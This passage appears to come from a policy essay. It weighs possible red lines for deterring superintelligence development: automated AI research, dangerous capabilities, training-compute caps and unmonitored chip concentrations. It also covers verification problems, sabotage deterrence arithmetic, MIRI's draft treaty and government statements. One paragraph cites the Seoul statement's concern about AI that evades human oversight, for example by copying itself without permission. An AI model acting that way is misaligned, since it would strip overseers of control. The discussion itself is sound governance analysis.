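Such gradual progress makes it hard to tell when someone has crossed Hendrycks's line. The word "fully" also leaves a loophole. If AI systems did 95% of the research almost instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, research would go 20 times faster. At 99% it would go 100 times faster. A company could therefore keep a few people to approve experiments, truthfully deny that its research was fully automated, and still get most of the speed its rivals feared.

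### Named dangerous capabilities

A government could instead forbid AI systems that have particular capabilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. This line is easy to explain because it directly prohibits what makes the systems dangerous.

However, a foreign state can't test a model it doesn't have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has a comparable measurement of what an AI system might do.

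Even the developers may not know they are about to cross the line, and a threat cannot deter a company from crossing it by accident. MIRI points out that developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that they can make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools or further training.

A state may also have no time left to act. By the time a test reveals a dangerous capability, the model already exists as a set of files that its owner can copy. Destroying the data centre that produced it would not destroy a copy stored elsewhere.

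### A limit on training computation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². These limits are easy to state, and they are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training another model with that much computation.

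Satellites can help analysts estimate how many chips a building contains, but they can't count the operations those chips perform. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly right for an Nvidia H100, the time needed to reach the banned level is as follows.

| Chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | About two years |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours |

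The owner of a large data centre could therefore cross the line within a day, long before a foreign government could agree on a response. A much higher limit would leave more time, but it would also permit more capable systems. With 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take nearly four months.

Any fixed limit also becomes weaker as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, in five years 16 chips could produce in three days what takes them two years now. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

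Jason Ross Arnold also argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computation and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter as much. DeepSeek-R1 cost far less to develop than comparable American models, and senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

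### Unmonitored concentrations of chips

MIRI prefers lines that a state would cross earlier, when it makes advanced chips or gathers them in one place. The draft treaty sets one such line, a limit of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites.

A foreign state would have a much better chance of noticing a large violation. It could look for construction, power lines and cooling equipment, follow shipments of chips, and listen to suppliers and whistleblowers. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum. The state would usually have months or years to respond, because a project has to obtain its chips and build its data centre before it can train anything. Israel similarly had time to bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria before they were running.

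Scher and colleagues admit that a state which abandoned the treaty with its data centres intact might build superintelligence quickly. If the world had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to let the chips exist because the chips also have harmless uses.

A limit of 16 chips makes sense for a treaty with inspectors but not for a threat of force. Sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, which a state could hide in any basement. A great power that threatened to bomb anyone with more than 16 would either be bluffing or have to bomb buildings on very poor evidence. A threat of force would need a much higher limit, perhaps 10,000 chips, so that violations would be both visible and dangerous.

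Inspection is also difficult because data centres contain secrets that have nothing to do with AI training. The United States is unlikely to let Chinese inspectors walk through one that its intelligence agencies use to spy on China. Arnold adds that a country cannot easily tell whether foreign agents want to check its progress or steal its methods.

| Line | What outsiders might notice | Time left after a crossing | Main weakness |
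|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | Reports from informants, chips moved to internal work | Months or years, or possibly less | AI takes over research gradually |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test results, if the developer shares them | Perhaps none | Even the developer may not know |
| Training computation | Number of chips and power use, but not the run itself | Hours to months | Better methods need less computation |
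| Unmonitored chips | Construction, power supply and chip shipments | Months or years for a new site | It catches many harmless projects |

The chip line seems the best of the four for a state prepared to use force. It limits something physical, and an adversary would know when it was about to cross it. But it also forbids a great deal that would do no harm.

That also makes false alarms likely. In Arnold's example, American intelligence sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is racing towards superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres outside the treaty, of which 20 contain forbidden projects. An intelligence agency identifies 18 of the 20 but also wrongly suspects 5% of the other 980, which is 49. Only 18 of the 67 sites it suspects, or 27%, contain forbidden projects, even though the agency is right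 about 95% of all the sites.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Even a well-chosen line will not deter if the threatened response is too weak. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats several objections from a critique of MAIM that he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, also of RAND. They doubt that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious threshold for an attack, so each side would watch the other with suspicion "verging on paranoia", which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

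Their simplest objection is that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds and costs 5 to run, and sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping it. Continuing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15, while stopping is worth nothing. Stopping would be the better choice only if sabotage had more than a 95% chance of success, or if the saboteurs threatened further harm worth more than 15.

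A success rate that high is unlikely. MIRI points out that developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. A state that wanted to do more than slow a rival would have to threaten wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

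The threatened state could also make its own threats. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer to risk American dominance than to risk sabotaging an American data centre. They add that the United States could refuse to accept MAIM, promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, and hide its progress. The allies face the same problem with Russia's promise to retaliate.

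Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI projects are unusually exposed. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most of the companies is poor. The Emirati government's interest in putting parts of its AI campus inside mountains suggests this may not last. But hardening a project takes money and time, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue sabotage would be useful even if it only slowed a rival or pushed it towards less dangerous methods. That seems reasonable, but these aims are more modest than preventing superintelligence, and they would not satisfy anyone who thought superintelligence would kill everyone whenever it arrived.

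### How precise the line has to be

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. Laws often rely on words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to attack anyone who builds "AGI", or AI that matches human abilities, would be too vague. Governments could start with a rough line and clarify it in regular talks. If the talks failed, they could use a small act of sabotage to tell the other side that it had gone too far.

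The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. Everyone would recognise cutting off a country's power as a hostile act, whereas a company that hands a little more of its research to AI each month may not think it has crossed a line. Rivals also have good reasons besides American threats not to attack the grid, but strong commercial and military reasons to improve their AI. Small acts of sabotage would be a risky way to show where the line is, since the victim might not know who was responsible or what it had done wrong.

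Vagueness does have one advantage. If a state said it would attack at 95% automation, a rival could safely go up to 94%. As the example of the secret line showed, uncertainty about where the line is can make a challenger more cautious, provided it expects a severe response.

Under a 2026 proposal, France, Britain and other willing European states would announce early, in deliberately ambiguous terms, that they might intervene if anyone let AI automate much of AI research outside a shared international project, or refused to show others how their chips were being used. They would address the warning to every country, including the United States. Their response would start with trade restrictions and could escalate to missile strikes, but no step would follow automatically. The warning would be intended partly to shock the public and experts in other countries into supporting cooperation.

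If European governments would eventually feel threatened enough to issue such a warning, it would be safer to do so before a crisis. But AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so if the line were vague, such as AI doing "much" of AI research, somebody might already have crossed it by the time the warning appeared. If the Europeans then did nothing, they would show that they hadn't meant the warning. American leaders would also find it hard to believe that France would fire missiles at the United States, which it relies on as its strongest ally. The early steps, such as restricting access to the European market, would be much easier to believe.

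### Gradual pressure or a single strike

MIRI's draft treaty also relies on small steps, with incentives to join coming before threats. Members would get supervised access to chips, and richer members would help poorer ones with expertise and the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy advanced chips or the machines that make them, and members might ban imports of AI services from those countries. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or work on banned research anywhere. Since chips wear out and become obsolete, a country cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind.

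If a non-signatory still pursued superintelligence, members would move from diplomacy and sanctions to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or destroying its hardware. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice, help the others make sure that it could not build dangerous systems, and accept that they might use force if it later tried to build them.

These measures are also meant to reassure members. A country that has given up its own AI projects needs to know that an outsider won't overtake it. If members doubted that they could stop a dash for superintelligence, some might leave the treaty and join the race.

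Yudkowsky's version for North Korea also begins with diplomacy, but then goes straight from a demand to an airstrike. The draft treaty's intermediate steps would let the allies show their resolve at little risk, as Schelling recommended, and correct some of their mistakes. The earlier example had 67 suspected sites, 49 of them innocent, and assumed that each strike carries an expected loss of 6 from nuclear retaliation. If sanctions and a demand for inspection cleared 40 of the innocent sites, the allies would avoid 40 × 6 = 240 in expected losses.

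The delay might allow some of the 18 real projects to finish. If each has a 15% chance of causing extinction, and extinction counts as a loss of 100, each finished project means an expected loss of 15, compared with 6 for a strike. Waiting is then better even if all 18 finish, because the extra loss is only 18 × 9 = 162. If the chance of extinction is 50%, the extra loss is 44 per finished project, and waiting is better only if no more than five finish. A government that thinks AI is extremely dangerous therefore has a reason to skip steps, so it matters that the line leaves plenty of time.

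The draft treaty has weaknesses. The whole Executive Council would have to agree to inspect a suspicious site, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres. Countries that had not signed would not have to admit inspectors. The treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately if it saw a security risk, and the change would stand for 30 days unless the Council objected. That flexibility might be necessary when AI is advancing quickly, but a project that a country outside the treaty had started legally could become a target.

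### What governments have said

Governments have been much more cautious than these writers. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead. Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use would matter as much as having the best model.

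In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union came closer to describing a line. They agreed to work out thresholds at which the most advanced AI would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. The dangers they named included AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight, for example by copying itself without permission.

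Such thresholds would resemble the line around dangerous capabilities, but the statement does not threaten force. Agreed thresholds could still help a government that later wanted to declare a line, because it could start from a description that others had already accepted.

No government seems to have declared publicly that it would use force to stop another country's AI development, although a private warning could easily have gone unreported. Iran did threaten Stargate UAE, but to hurt its enemies during a war, not because it objected to what the site might produce.

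Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single advance would give either side complete dominance. He would support the promise with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and data centres that are harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes making the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little.

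A promise not to attack each other's data centres, like the agreement between India and Pakistan on nuclear installations, could reduce the fear of a surprise attack. It makes sense if the main danger is that one country might dominate another. If the danger is that a single project might kill everyone, well-protected data centres make it worse, because nobody could stop the project from outside. Governments that made this promise and later changed their minds would find any line around AI development harder to enforce.
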